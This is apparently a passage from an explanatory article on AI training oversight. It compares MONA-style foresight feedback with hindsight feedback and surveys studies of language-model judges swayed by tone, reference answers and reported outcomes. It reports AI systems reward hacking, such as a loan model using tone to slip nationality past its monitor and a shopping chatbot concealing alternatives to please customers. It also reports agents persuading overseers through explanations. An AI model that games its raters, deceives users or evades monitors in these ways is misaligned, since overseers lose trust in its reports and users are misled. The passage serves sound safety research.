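Farquhar and colleagues discuss the shopping research. They regard telling people what they want to hear as a single-step problem, which MONA can't solve, and cite their own loan experiment as a case where hindsight feedback failed. They argue that it will be safer to use foresight feedback for future superhuman systems and address single-step problems in other ways.

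But the two experiments differed in whether the model could influence the result. In the loan experiment, the frozen copy read the summary, so the model could change the result by changing the summary's tone. In the shopping simulation, the chatbot couldn't change whether a television had an 8K screen. Simulated results that don't depend on the system's output remove the incentive to tamper that real results create, because the system can't get a better result by interfering with whatever produces it.

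The shopping simulation was only partly independent in this sense. The chatbot could influence which product the customer bought, but not whether that product met the requirement. The dishwasher customer got a satisfactory result because the chatbot had steered the choice and concealed the alternative.

Even that partial independence may be hard to achieve for an agent on a long task. A simulation of what happens after step 3 would normally include the agent's own steps 4 to 100, which might complete a cheat that step 3 began. According to Farquhar and colleagues, a perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one would at least not teach the agent to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out.

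| Source of the reward | What a system could still exploit |
|---|---|
| The user's forecast | The user's trust in what the system says |
| A simulated result the system can't influence | The user's choices, and errors already in the simulator |
| The overseer's prediction of each step's usefulness | The overseer's mistakes within a single step |
| A result that another model helps to produce | That model's reactions to the system's output |
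| The real result | Anything that improves the measured result, including tampering over many steps |

MONA is therefore vulnerable to the problem that hindsight feedback was designed to reduce. Farquhar and colleagues show formally that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards but has an incentive to influence its current approval. They allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer rates it, which could help the overseer recognize a good idea they would otherwise miss. They warn that this also makes single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can use the explanation to persuade the overseer.

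The methods could perhaps be combined by having an overseer check an agent's claims against facts the agent can't influence, such as the contents of a file, without seeing what the agent's later actions achieved. Neither team tested this. One drawback is that an overseer who never sees results can't learn from them that a surprising step was good. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they judged the risks still low enough for developers to rely on finding and fixing bad behaviour.

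### When a model does the rating

Language models supplied much of the feedback in both projects, and a long-standing worry is that they overlook bad reasoning when the final answer is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested this on pairs of solutions to 500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Both solutions reached the correct answer, but one explained it better. A language model then rewrote the better-explained solution so that its reasoning made no sense but its answer stayed the same.

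Eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, compared the solutions before and after this change. The typical model lowered the probability that the rewritten solution was better by 0.83, equivalent to a drop from 0.95 to 0.12. The older worry therefore looks out of date for these models, at least for blatant errors.

The errors were blatant, though. One rewritten solution used the Sphinx and a number of unicorn horns to find the price of a pen. The two solutions being compared also had the same right answer, so even a judge that gave most weight to answers could only tell them apart by their reasoning. A harder test would compare nonsense that reaches the right answer with sound reasoning that has an error in the last line.

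Lukassen and colleagues found that tone had a much bigger effect. When the better solution was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the ordinary language models from 2026 that they tested. The rewriting may also have made the solutions less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Still, the loan model used tone to get nationality past its monitor, so a system under training could exploit an AI step rater that reacts to tone.

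*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that giving an AI judge a correct solution usually makes it more reliable but also creates a new weakness. With a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.0% on ordinary pairs of answers. The researchers then had another model alter the weaker answer in each pair to exploit the judge's reliance on the reference. On those pairs, having the reference lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 1.7 points.

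Two of the errors they describe are especially relevant to rating steps. Judges gave too much credit to answers that merely looked like the reference, for example by using "therefore" or "let x be". They also penalized valid solutions that took a different route, even when the reference was entirely correct. In the mathematical part of the study, judges had to locate an error in a solution to an olympiad problem, which is close to what a step rater does. An attack counted as successful if a judge that had found the error could no longer find it after the solution was altered.

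These findings suggest that it may be wise to withhold reference solutions from model judges, as Lightman and colleagues did from their human raters. Li and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length were more easily misled, although they usually scored better overall. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Changing only the reported result

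A reference solution contains information about the problem, whereas the result of a gamble gives a judge no information about whether the gamble was wise. In the experiment described at the start of this article, judges became better at telling good runs from bad after seeing the verdict. Those verdicts were informative, so the experiment can't show whether model judges also react to uninformative results.

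*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separately changed the facts and the recorded outcomes of earlier cases while a language model decided a new one. The effect of the facts resembled a contrast effect, in which a case looks worse after a strong one. The outcomes pushed the decision in the opposite direction, which implies that favourable outcomes in earlier cases made the model more favourable to the new one. This differs from the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey studied, because the outcomes belonged to other cases and following precedent can be sensible. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, in which an earlier score for the same item pulled language models' judgments towards it. A reported success could have a similar effect.

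The problem may extend beyond ratings if agents keep notes on what worked. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines whether chance outcomes influence an agent's next decision through the lessons that language models write. An agent that wins a bad bet and records "take this bet again" would make the same mistake as the students who trusted a lucky card player.

A direct test of outcome bias in step raters would use decisions with stated odds and results settled by a random draw. The experimenter would show a model the same record with a success, with a failure and with no result, and ask it to rate the decision each time. Because the result would carry no information about the quality of the decision, it could not justify a gap between the first two ratings. Comparing them with the third would show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. This test should be easier with models than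 with people, because a model can judge each version in a fresh session with no memory of the others.
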